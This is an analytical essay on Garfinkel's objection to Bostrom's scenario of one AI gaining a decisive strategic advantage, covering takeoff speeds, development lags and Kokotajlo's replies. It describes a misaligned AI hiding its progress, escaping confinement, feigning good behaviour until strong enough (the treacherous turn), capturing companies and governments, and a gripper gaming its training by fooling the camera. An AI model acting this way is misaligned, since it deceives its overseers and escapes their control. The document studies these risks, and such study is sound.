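# Garfinkel's objection to the scenario of one AI taking over the world

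## Bostrom's argument that one AI could gain control

Garfinkel objects to an influential scenario in which one artificial intelligence (AI) system becomes so much more capable than everything around it that it can take over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the scenario at greatest length in *Superintelligence* (2014), while he directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the same institute, questioned it in a 2018 talk and then in a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He argued that if AI improves gradually, many capable systems will exist side by side, and no one of them could easily take control. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, credit Bostrom with the "most fleshed out version" of the case that Garfinkel disputes, so any judgement of the objection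 has to start with Bostrom's book.

### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as an agent's lead, in technology and other areas, that is large enough to let that agent achieve complete world domination. This is easy to confuse with a *singleton*, which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

Bostrom (2005) writes in *What is a Singleton?* that a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A sufficiently powerful AI would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Even a moral code could qualify, if it were prescriptive enough and everyone found it in their interest to adopt and enforce it. All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

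An agent can hold the advantage without ever forming a singleton. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had, or been in a position to achieve, a decisive military advantage. Bertrand Russell and some other prominent people wanted it to threaten or launch a first strike. The American government instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin refused because he expected his side to be outvoted, and the American monopoly never led to a singleton. A singleton could also form without any agent holding the advantage, if states created a world government by treaty even though none of them had ever been strong enough to conquer the rest.

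A *single-AI takeover* requires both parts. One AI system gains a decisive strategic advantage, and it uses it.

### Takeoff and its three speeds

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom says it begins when a machine matches the general intellectual ability of a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. It ends at "strong superintelligence", which is vastly above the combined intellect of humanity. He fixes both human baselines at their 2014 levels so that they do not change as people improve. Before takeoff ends, the system may pass what he calls the crossover, after which its own work contributes more to its improvement than human work does.

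In chapter 4 of the book, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In chapter 5, a fast takeoff may last weeks and a slow one "many years or decades". A ten-year takeoff is therefore borderline by the first definition and slow by the second. Bostrom distinguishes these speeds because they allow people different responses. In a slow takeoff, governments could try out successive policies and negotiate treaties. In a moderate one, they could use existing institutions but would have little chance to build new ones. In a fast one, almost everything would depend on preparations made beforehand.

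Later writers use "slow" differently, which causes confusion. AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop, lists Bostrom's durations alongside a test from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. This test measures economic growth, whereas Bostrom's durations measure the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. The online post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* treats the test as one common definition, but also contains the objection that AI might improve slowly yet barely affect the economy until just before transforming it, in which case there would be no slow doubling. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* uses "soft takeoff" in a similar way, to mean continuous growth spread over many projects, like the Industrial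 Revolution.

A three-year takeoff may therefore be "slow" or "soft" in the later vocabulary. Bostrom would call it moderate, and he leaves the outcome of moderate takeoffs open.

### The argument in six premises

Bostrom does not number his steps, but spread over several chapters they come to this:

1. An AI reaches human level.
2. It then improves rapidly, through more computing power and by improving itself.
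3. The takeoff is shorter than the *lag*, the time the nearest rival needs to reach the point where the leader is now.
4. The leader therefore has no peer when it becomes superintelligent.
5. It can then stop its rivals, and has reason to do so.
6. If its goals are wrong, people cannot correct it.

Bostrom commits to very little on premise 1. He thinks human-level AI is somewhat likely to arrive this century and says the book does not depend on a particular date.

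Most of chapter 4 is about rapid improvement. Bostrom writes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as dI/dt = O/R, where O is "optimization power", the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. Growth is fast if O is large or R is small. He gives several reasons why R might be small around human level. A program that runs on a personal computer could be given thousands of times as much hardware for about a million dollars, though one that already fills a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale. An AI that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at machine speed, could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. He expects O to rise as success attracts money and researchers, and to rise again once the AI does much of the design work itself.

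Bostrom shows how much the crossover could matter with a case in which outside effort is a constant c and the system's capability, I, doubles every 18 months before the crossover. This implies that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, and hence that dI/dt = cI. At the crossover the system contributes as much as everyone else, and growth then follows dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months. Capability has risen only tenfold about fifteen and a half months after the crossover, but a thousandfold by 17.9 months, on Bostrom's figures. At 18 months the formula gives an infinite value, so physical limits would have intervened before then.

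Bostrom offers this as an illustration, and it depends on the assumption that recalcitrance keeps falling. If recalcitrance is constant and the AI does all the work on itself, the same equation gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence, growth would be linear. Bostrom concedes that nobody knows the shape of the recalcitrance curve in the region that matters. His explosive example takes a year and a half from the crossover, which makes it a moderate takeoff by his own classification.

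Premise 3 compares the leading project's head start with the length of the takeoff. If the leader is six months ahead and takeoff lasts one week, it finishes before its rival has begun, and for nearly half a year the world contains one superintelligence and nothing close to it. If takeoff lasts ten years, the rival is already nine and a half years into its own takeoff when the leader finishes. Whether the six-month gap still matters then depends on how fast capability is rising at the end. The dispute over gradual progress is largely about how the size of the lead relates to the speed of progress.

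Premise 4 does not follow from the earlier premises alone, because "the leader" can mean two things. In chapter 5 it is mostly a project run by people. In chapter 6 Bostrom argues that the AI holds the more immediate power and might assert itself against the project that built it. In *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) adds that copies of one AI could together outdo all of humanity and still hold no decisive strategic advantage, because different people across society might control them. She says technologies usually spread this way. A single AI can take over only if the leading system acts as one agent, and being the most capable does not guarantee that.

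Bostrom argues that a full superintelligence could stop its rivals because it would have six kinds of skill: raising its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and producing wealth. In his takeover scenario, the AI at first works covertly and hides its progress from its programmers. It may talk or hack its way out of an isolated computer, and it acts openly only when resistance no longer matters.

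Bostrom explains the AI's motive by asking what restrains people in a similar position. Few people would stake all they own on an even chance of doubling it, because additional resources matter less to them the more they have. An AI need not value resources this way. Human plotters also have to fear each other. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the other twenty-five, so everyone has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. An AI that is a single agent does not face this problem. With a great enough technological lead, it might also lose very little by taking over. Bostrom adds that, for a wide range of final aims, an agent does better if it gathers resources and removes threats to itself.

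Premise 6 is the step from a decisive lead to catastrophe. Bostrom holds that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that it would be technically easier to build a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. Such a machine would still have reason to acquire resources, and people depend on resources and are made of them. Testing it in confinement would not reveal the problem, because an AI with bad goals has good reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Bostrom calls this change in behaviour the treacherous turn. Without a decisive lead, an AI with the same goals would meet resistance that might succeed.

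### Lags in past technology races

Bostrom uses history to estimate how long a lag is realistic. Lags have shrunk over long periods. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, while inventions of the last century spread within years. For a closer comparison, he estimates very roughly how far the nearest follower was behind in six technologies that the superpowers regarded as strategically important.

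| Technology | Leader | Nearest follower | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
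| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

From these six cases, Bostrom concludes that a lag of a few months to a few years is typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. The evidence is thin because all six cases come from one rivalry between two states, and Bostrom admits that the figures depend on what counts as an equivalent capability. He counts 36 months for the fusion bomb, ending with a Soviet test in 1955, but the lag would be under a year if he counted to a 1953 test that used some fusion. He also doubts that bombs and rockets are the best comparison for software. Mathematical discoveries may be closer, and he mentions public-key cryptography, which British government cryptographers knew in the early 1970s and academics found in 1976 and 1978. Large software projects might be closer still,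 but he has no precise figures for them because their makers release them in stages and rival products are hard to compare.

Several things could make the lag in AI longer or shorter than these. Followers can copy a leader, steal from it or learn from its success that the thing is possible, and a thief could carry AI software away on a memory stick. But a follower too far behind may no longer understand the leader's work well enough to copy it, and if an AI runs its own development, competitors have no disgruntled employees to hire away. Bostrom expects surveillance and globalisation to shorten lags but not eliminate them, because a team that has chosen the worse of two approaches may need months to switch even if it can watch the other team closely. More competitors would narrow the gap between the first two, but he observes that usually only a handful are serious.

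### How the conclusion depends on speed

Bostrom then compares the lags with the takeoff speeds and concludes that in a fast takeoff, it is highly unlikely that two projects would be taking off at once. In a moderate takeoff, two projects could easily overlap or not, and in a slow one, several projects would very probably take off in parallel.

Bostrom adds that the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if its takeoff overlaps with a rival's. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months ahead. The two takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. A takeoff shorter than the lag is therefore sufficient for his conclusion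 but not necessary, so showing only that the takeoff will outlast the lag does not refute him.

Still, Bostrom's argument for the single-AI outcome is conditional on a fast takeoff. He thinks a slow takeoff is improbable and expects any takeoff to be explosive. But he grants that no change of such size has happened so quickly outside myth and religion, and he ends chapter 4 by saying that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded". One can therefore accept his claims about what would follow from a fast takeoff and still deny that there will be one.

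Christiano argued roughly this as early as 2014, in a guest contribution to Grace's notes and in the discussion below it. He agreed with Bostrom that a project whose abilities rose quickly enough could gain a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rise caught most of the world unprepared, but he thought such a rise unlikely. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and without a rapid change he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. Garfinkel also disputes the sudden rise, the *jump* that would put one system far above anything before it. Without a jump, the likely result is a world of several superintelligent powers, which Bostrom discusses in a separate chapter and does not think would necessarily be attractive or long-lasting.

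## What Garfinkel objects to

Garfinkel first put his doubts to a large audience in 2018 at EA Global in London, a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. A growing number of them were moving into work on AI, and Garfinkel asked whether the published arguments justified this. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) describes a standard disaster story that he found in Bostrom's book and in earlier essays by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this story, one AI system suddenly becomes dominant. Its designers have given it a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and they cannot stop it from taking over the world's resources to pursue that goal.

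Garfinkel found it hard to connect the scenario of one AI taking over the world to anything that looked plausible, partly because it relied on "massive jumps in the capabilities of a single system". He gave almost no argument on this point in the talk. He reminded his listeners that he was not a technical researcher and referred them to Grace and Christiano for the reasons.

Garfinkel gave his own reasons in the interview with Howie Lempel, which Lempel and colleagues published on 9 July 2020 as episode 81 of the 80,000 Hours podcast (some references wrongly call it number 72). In an online question thread he opened after the release, Garfinkel said they had recorded the interview about a year earlier. A member of the 80,000 Hours staff put the gap at nine months and added that the two had re-recorded some parts. His remarks about the current state of AI therefore mostly describe 2019.

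Garfinkel makes three objections in the interview. Two concern goals. He thinks that engineers shape a system's goals and abilities together, and that they won't necessarily build a harmful system just because most possible designs would be harmful. Only the third, his objection to the jump, bears on whether a single AI could get far ahead of everything else.

### The brain in a box

Garfinkel calls this scenario *brain in a box*, a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. In it, AI keeps improving for some time without changing the world much. There may be self-driving cars and programs that diagnose diseases from images, but each does one narrow thing. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, someone has a single system that is about as good as a person at most mental tasks, and not much better or worse at any of them.

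A further jump could follow, from this human-like system to a radically superintelligent one. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that the classic writings argue at length for this further jump but mostly take the arrival of the brain in a box for granted. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) calls the abrupt arrival "sudden emergence" and the further jump an "explosive aftermath". He objects that people conflate the two, and he considers sudden emergence less likely. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* defines it as a discontinuity *to* artificial general intelligence (AGI), as opposed to a discontinuity *from* AGI.

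Most of Bostrom's case for rapid improvement starts from a machine that has already reached human level. Garfinkel could not recall anything in *Superintelligence* that weighed the "brain in a box" scenario against a more gradual approach to human level. He objects partly to this omission, which matters because the way AI reaches human level determines what other capable systems exist when takeoff begins.

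### Two gradual alternatives

Garfinkel calls his main alternative *smooth expansion*. Each year, AI systems can collectively do some tasks they could not do before, such as beating the best human at chess. Individual systems also gradually become more general, act over longer periods and need less supervision. Eventually, one system can do everything a person can. By then it may already be far better than people at most tasks, and there are many other very competent systems, some of which have already transformed the economy or politics.

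Bostrom's starting point for takeoff is hard to identify in such a world, because the first machine to match an ordinary adult in general ability would already be superhuman in most respects.

The other alternative comes from *Reframing Superintelligence*, in which Eric Drexler, Garfinkel's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that very general systems might never matter much. Most systems of the time were specialised, and it was easier to train a separate program for each Atari game than one program that played them all well. Growing economies and larger organisms also tend to specialise, and people who worried about general systems would have a reason to build narrow ones. Garfinkel did not choose between the two pictures, and thought the most likely outcome might be some odd mixture that would be hard to describe. Drexler's picture is harder to reconcile with a single-AI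 takeover than the other one, because no one system would have all the skills that Bostrom's scenario requires.

Garfinkel expects gradual progress mainly because technology usually develops that way. AI, too, seemed to him to advance through many small improvements and steady growth in computing power. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* supports this expectation. It reports that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seem to be rare, and it finds the arguments for treating AGI as an exception unconvincing, though not decisively so. It also notes that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity, and Garfinkel's objection depends on that link.

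Garfinkel knew of several arguments for a jump, and he most wanted to see the analogy with evolution developed. Rather few generations and mutations separate humans, who have been to the moon, from ancestors who could make only very crude tools. If AI research retraced human evolution in a century, nothing interesting might happen until the last year or even the last month. Garfinkel said a careful attempt to map human evolution onto AI development could change his mind, but he knew of no version of the argument longer than a page.

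Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that one fairly simple insight might take AI most of the way to human level. Garfinkel thought this fitted badly with the piecemeal progress he saw. Others argued that the brain's computing power was not very different from that used to train AI systems, so human-level AI was near and would therefore have to arrive abruptly. Garfinkel said he could not follow every step of this argument.

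He also reported the criticism that he gave these arguments too little weight merely because nobody had written them up. The criticism has some force, because the lack of a long published case for a jump is weak evidence that there will be none. Without that evidence, Garfinkel relies almost entirely on the general record of technology.

### The objection in four steps

Garfinkel's main target is the jump, and he never sets out a numbered argument against single-AI takeover. His remarks do fit together into one, however:

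1. The abilities of AI systems, and their generality, rise gradually.
2. The first fully general system therefore appears among many other very capable ones.
3. Some of those systems help people to constrain it, and smaller failures, including failed attempts at deception, give warning.
4. It is therefore hard to see how one system could become able to destroy the world before anyone noticed the problem.

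Garfinkel argues for gradual progress, for the reasons just given, but he mostly assumes that capable systems will be widely distributed. Gradual progress guarantees that a new system has close predecessors, but a single company could own all of them. He partly acknowledges this when he tells Lempel and colleagues that his conclusion holds if progress is continuous enough and capabilities are "sufficiently distributed".

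The same gap appears in an exchange about when a runaway lead might begin. Lempel suggested that the natural starting point was when one AI system could contribute more to AI research than all the others combined, rather than when AI reached human-level ability. Garfinkel agreed that such a system might well extend its lead, but answered that it could exist only if a jump had already happened. That is true if the system overtook the rest suddenly, but a project that grew slightly faster than its rivals for many years could reach the same position without any jump.

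Garfinkel has most to say about warnings. He expects flawed training methods to cause minor accidents long before they cause a catastrophe, which would give researchers time to test remedies on simpler systems. Lempel objected with Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI hides its aims until it is powerful enough to act on them. Garfinkel replied that less competent systems would try to deceive people first, and some would fail. Even if deception succeeded nine times out of ten, people who had deployed millions of systems would catch some of them. He compared this to children, who lie even though adults often catch them, and supposed that lying well takes practice.

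Garfinkel's example of early deception was a simulated robotic gripper that learned in training to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it seemed to be touching the object when it was not. The example shows that training can reward the appearance of success. It is much weaker evidence about a system that understands its situation and hides a goal until it is strong enough to act, because nothing suggests that the gripper understood it was misleading anyone.

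A warning helps only if people respond to it. Garfinkel hoped that developers would not "plough ahead" with systems that kept failing in alarming ways, but he offered little evidence for this. He compared the situation to climate change, which people saw coming and still have not dealt with adequately, but he thought the warning had left the world much better off.

Garfinkel says less about how other AI systems would restrain a dangerous one. People might use them to monitor it, detect deception or do safety research, all of which require AI systems that people can trust.

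Garfinkel concludes only that he has "a lot of trouble understanding" how a system could come to threaten the world in such conditions without people noticing problems earlier. He is asking defenders of the scenario for an explanation, but he has not proved that they have none. He adds that his argument weakens as progress becomes less continuous, because people would have less time to notice problems and fewer systems in which to notice them, and the newest system would resemble its predecessors less.

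### How confident he was

Garfinkel put the chance of a jump as large as the classic arguments imagine below 10 percent, and called the figure "somewhat made up". To explain what he meant by large, he borrowed a measure from Christiano, who thought it very unlikely that the world economy would suddenly have a year of 50 percent growth. Garfinkel thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that growth would eventually become radically faster, once research no longer depended on a limited supply of human workers. If that happened, he thought there was less than a 5 percent chance that the change would take about two years or less. He added that he did not really know where these numbers came from. He was also estimating how abruptly the world as a whole might change, whereas a decisive strategic advantage depends on how far the leading project is ahead of the next one.

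Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that his credence in existential safety failures, meaning AI accidents that would end or permanently ruin human civilisation, had fallen roughly tenfold since *Superintelligence* convinced him. That fall reflects all three of his objections, so the share due to his doubts about the jump is unknown. In the later thread, he put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.1 and 1 percent, and he called sudden emergence one of the issues that most affect such estimates.

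Garfinkel did not intend his objections to show that AI is safe. He compared himself to someone who reads a mathematical proof, rejects one of its assumptions and cannot fill in some of its steps. That reader should not conclude that the theorem is false, because a different assumption might work or someone else might supply the missing steps. He still thought AI safety deserved far more money, and pointed out that the 2017 film *The Boss Baby* had cost more than the world had ever spent on long-term AI safety and governance research. He even thought researchers might be right to concentrate on unlikely scenarios such as the brain in a box, since technical safety problems may be easier to solve than the political problems of a gradual transition.

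### Replies in 2020

Søren Elverlin replied in 80 minutes of video for the AISafety.com Reading Group. He objected that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticises do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Garfinkel had said something similar about the brain in a box, which he presented as an unstated background to the classic arguments. Bostrom's claims about the speed of takeoff do not need that background, because they start from human-level AI, but his claim that the leader will have no peer is harder to defend without it.

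Elverlin also thought Lempel should have pressed harder on one question, and Lempel later agreed. Lempel had asked why narrow systems that were good at programming AI would not lead quickly to human-level AI. Garfinkel answered about applied science in general. His example was computer chips, whose production involves so many different tasks that machines would take them over gradually, with no single year in which science became automated. But much of AI research consists of writing and testing software, and Garfinkel's answer does not rule out that this might be automated well before chip factories are.

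In the question thread, Wei Dai, who had written about AI risk for years, objected to a line in Garfinkel's slides implying that nobody had noticed the flaws until recently. Garfinkel said he had not meant this and named Hanson and Grace as earlier critics. In the interview he had praised both, along with a long blog post by Brian Tomasik, and he thought Hanson's case for piecemeal progress had held up well. In the thread he also credited a 2018 post by Christiano with changing many people's minds about fast takeoff, though he saw no reason someone could not have written it in the mid-2000s.

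Another participant suggested that the classic arguments were sound in the abstract but that people had applied them too literally. Garfinkel partly agreed. He accepted Bostrom's claims about AI goals and the pursuit of power, but thought they fell far short of establishing a high risk. He also thought the classic arguments' premise of sudden and localised growth might be false, but he did not think the basic worry depended on it. In his view, people could not stop AI systems that were more powerful than them and had different goals, even if those systems had arrived gradually.

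Asked whether a single AI might come out on top even after a fairly slow takeoff with only a small discontinuity, Garfinkel replied that smoother progress makes it harder to explain how one group could get far ahead, but he was unsure how much unevenness it would take. He also said that if the world contained several very advanced systems and most were badly misaligned, pursuing goals that people do not share, he would not count on them to balance each other out. He compared this to endangered gorillas, which should not count on being saved by wars between human communities. He expected the benefits of gradual progress to come mainly from warnings and the chance to learn by trial and error. He did not regard the spread of power as a major benefit in itself where misalignment was the concern.

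This changes how to read the third step. Other AI systems protect people only if enough of them do what people want, and just having many of them helps little.

### His views in 2023

In May 2023 Garfinkel, by then acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, returned to the subject in another long podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*. He was as doubtful about the jump as before. He compared the classic version to an economy that grows a thousandfold in a day after a long period when little happened, though he admitted he might be exaggerating. The comparison fits the fastest of Bostrom's takeoffs but not his slower worked example.

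Garfinkel also had a better answer to the question about AI that programs AI. In the classic story, a system rewrites its own code, immediately becomes a better programmer, and repeats the process. Garfinkel pointed out that a modern machine learning system gets its abilities from a long training process that uses huge amounts of data and computing power, so changing the training code does not instantly make the existing system more capable. This is a good reason to doubt an intelligence explosion within hours, but it does not rule out a lead that builds up over several rounds of training. Garfinkel left open how large a discontinuity would have to be for the risk to be severe.

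Garfinkel imagined a future GPT-8 that wanted to take over the world while people could still ask GPT-7 how to stop it. In this example, GPT-7 is both honest and capable enough to help, as the gorilla comparison implies it would have to be. He also thought there might be a period when some systems were deceptive but could not do anything catastrophic, and that developers might use that time to learn how to build better systems.

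Garfinkel now put more weight on the possibility that ordinary training would produce systems that did not try to take over at all. If developers consistently penalise violent behaviour, a system might merely learn to wait until nobody could punish it, or it might come to avoid violence for its own sake. He thought people underrated the latter possibility, and he cited human evolution in support. Most people would refuse to kill a chimpanzee with their bare hands for ten dollars, even in secret, although natural selection hardly ever punished killing animals. But he found the comparison only partly reassuring, because some people feel no such aversion and evolution has also given humans concerns that no one would have predicted.

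Garfinkel told Hear This Idea that he had recently been putting the existential risk from AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. That was below the average in his field but well above the 0.1 to 1 percent he had given in 2020. His doubts about the jump had not softened, so something else presumably raised his estimate. He still expected that closer study would make most of the arguments for catastrophe look weaker. He also returned to his comparison with a flawed proof, and thought there was perhaps a 10 percent chance that someone would fill in the gaps and find that the proof had been valid.

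## Whether gradual progress prevents a decisive lead

Garfinkel's objection works only if gradual progress leaves the leading AI project with close rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, challenged that assumption in the 2019 AI Impacts post on soft takeoff. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or a single AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

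### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Kokotajlo thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of defeating the whole world of around 1910. No country got thirty years ahead of its contemporaries, but leads of three years or 0.3 years are fairly common in technology. Three years would bring as much change as thirty did if progress were ten times faster, and 0.3 years would if it were a hundred times faster.

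Kokotajlo also answered the objection that such a leader would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project chooses whether to publish or hoard its discoveries, and it can use its own hoard plus everything public. The project with the largest hoard therefore always has the most to work with, even if all the others together discover far more. He imagined the leading companies keeping their work secret for some years, funded by investors or governments, while leaks and sales cut a one-year lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, and it reaches the thirty-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

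By January 2021 Kokotajlo had found a more serious mistake. He wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. If a company has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 100 ideas a year, the company is a year ahead. If the rival starts finding 1,000 ideas a year, those 100 ideas give the company a lead of about five weeks, and it needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

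Kokotajlo illustrated this with two identical cars that accelerate one after the other on a highway ramp. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered three seconds earlier is still three seconds ahead at the top. This corresponds to every project keeping all its ideas to itself and progressing in proportion to the ideas it has. If only 10 percent of the leader's new ideas come from its own research and the other 90 percent are public, it is as if a strong wind supplied most of the acceleration and pushed both cars equally. The first car's lead in distance still grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

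On this corrected view, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as it was in the twentieth century to turn a three-year lead into a thirty-year one. Kokotajlo said in the discussion that his argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion. He still held two of its premises, that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough in a soft takeoff and that such leads are reasonably common today. He also guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably still gain the advantage, but he gave no calculation.

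The correction supports Garfinkel's objection only to the extent that the leader's progress comes from ideas its rivals also have. If the leader makes most of its progress in secret, its rivals lack those ideas, and its lead in time stops shrinking.

### How speed turns a short lag into a large gap

A constant lag can still produce a growing gap in ability. If capability doubles every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind the leader on the same exponential path, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable.

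| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a three-month lag | With a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3.5 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

The middle row is close to a measured rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about these estimates, reports that this length doubled about every 3.5 months among models released in 2024 and 2025, compared with every seven months in METR's original estimate. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate a slower doubling time of 5.5 months for the leading models, and puts their nearest freely downloadable competitors 4.4 months behind. The formula then gives a ratio of 1.74, which is also Mozilla's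 figure, so these competitors can handle tasks more than half as long as the leading models can and are still serious rivals.

The lead in the bottom row does not require a sudden jump in capability. Each model could be only slightly better than the one a few days before it, and the leader would still be eight times as capable as a follower three months behind. If the doubling time keeps falling, as in Bostrom's example of growth after the crossover, the ratio rises without limit while the lag stays the same. Kokotajlo's thirty-year rule is much harder to meet. Three months is one 120th of thirty years, so for a three-month lead to satisfy the rule, progress would have to be about 120 times faster than in the industrial era, which is slightly above the top of Christiano's range.

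Both calculations leave out a lot. The formula assumes that the follower gains nothing extra from the leader's work and that neither runs short of computing power. It also needs a meaningful scale of capability, and nobody knows how much military or political power an eightfold increase in task length would bring. Kokotajlo's rule treats an AI project like a country. A country thirty years ahead of its enemies would have had factories, fuel and trained crews, but an AI company three months ahead might only have better software, and its rivals could catch up while it was still building weapons. Kokotajlo called his model "a bit janky" when a commenter suggested that the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all.

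### What shortens or lengthens a lag

Publication shortens a lag most directly, because everyone can then use the leader's discovery. Besides the theft and hiring that Bostrom considered, a follower can use distillation, training its own model on a stronger one's outputs. The follower gains some of the stronger model's abilities without learning how its makers produced them, so a company that sells access to its best model also gives rivals material to learn from. If the company keeps the model private, it gives up revenue, and competitors that sell their technology can spend the proceeds on research.

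In his 2019 post for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo argued that leaks would not speed up as much as AI research, because spying still depends on people working their way into an organisation. Britain's laws against exporting its early industrial technology failed, but he thought one company could prevent leaks more easily than a whole economy. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Part of that delay was industrial, since the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium.

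Computer chips are a similar obstacle in AI. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A Chinese company that copied every American method might still be unable to train or run models on the same scale. Chips are less of an obstacle between the leading American companies, which all have a great deal of computing power.

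AI developers already keep substantial information secret. METR's evaluators report in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. OpenAI has been more open about one measure, perplexity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the figures even though they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A rival can see from such curves how far behind it is, but can't learn from them how to catch up.

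AI that does AI research could lengthen a lag more than any of these, because a company can use its best model internally before anyone outside has access to it. More of the leader's progress would then come from work it keeps to itself. But if the follower builds a similar model three months later, it gets the same help three months later. The lag stays at three months, as with the two cars, and the gap in ability depends on how fast both companies are progressing.

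### States, companies and sabotage

Christiano accepted part of Kokotajlo's argument. He thought a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually "win a war handily", and that this would take less time as progress sped up (quoted in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*). He did not expect the same of a company. A state already has an army and can tax a growing economy to pay for a secret project that no investor would fund for long.

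Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large organisations. He imagined a company taking over the American government, rather than fighting it, through lobbying and activism with the help of advanced technology, and "maybe some skullduggery". Usually, the company's own AI systems would already have taken over the company. An AI would need a smaller lead to start this way, since influencing officials takes less power than defeating an army. But it would have to capture a company, then a government, and then use that government to overcome other states. Each stage gives people another chance to notice, and Garfinkel's hope rests mostly on such chances.

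Rivals might also join together against a leader. Kokotajlo thought a coalition to share AI research would be harder to hold together than a trade embargo, because he believed the research depended on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be another project that could gain the advantage.

A weaker state might instead attack the leader's project. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post about a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, compares superintelligence to the first nuclear weapons. Whoever gets it first has a strong incentive to use it immediately, which gives anyone who expects to come second a strong reason to prevent that. If this is right, a large lead endangers the country that holds it, and sabotage might keep the competitors level.

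The nuclear precedent gives this argument little support. The United States did not attack during its monopoly, although John von Neumann wanted it to, and the Soviet Union responded by building its own bomb. Sabotage also requires the weaker side to know how far along the leader is, which companies hide. An attack on data centres would risk war and leave the leader's knowledge intact. A leader threatened with attack could even hide its progress and hurry. Sabotage by states also does little about a gap between two companies in the same country.

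### How far apart developers were in late 2026

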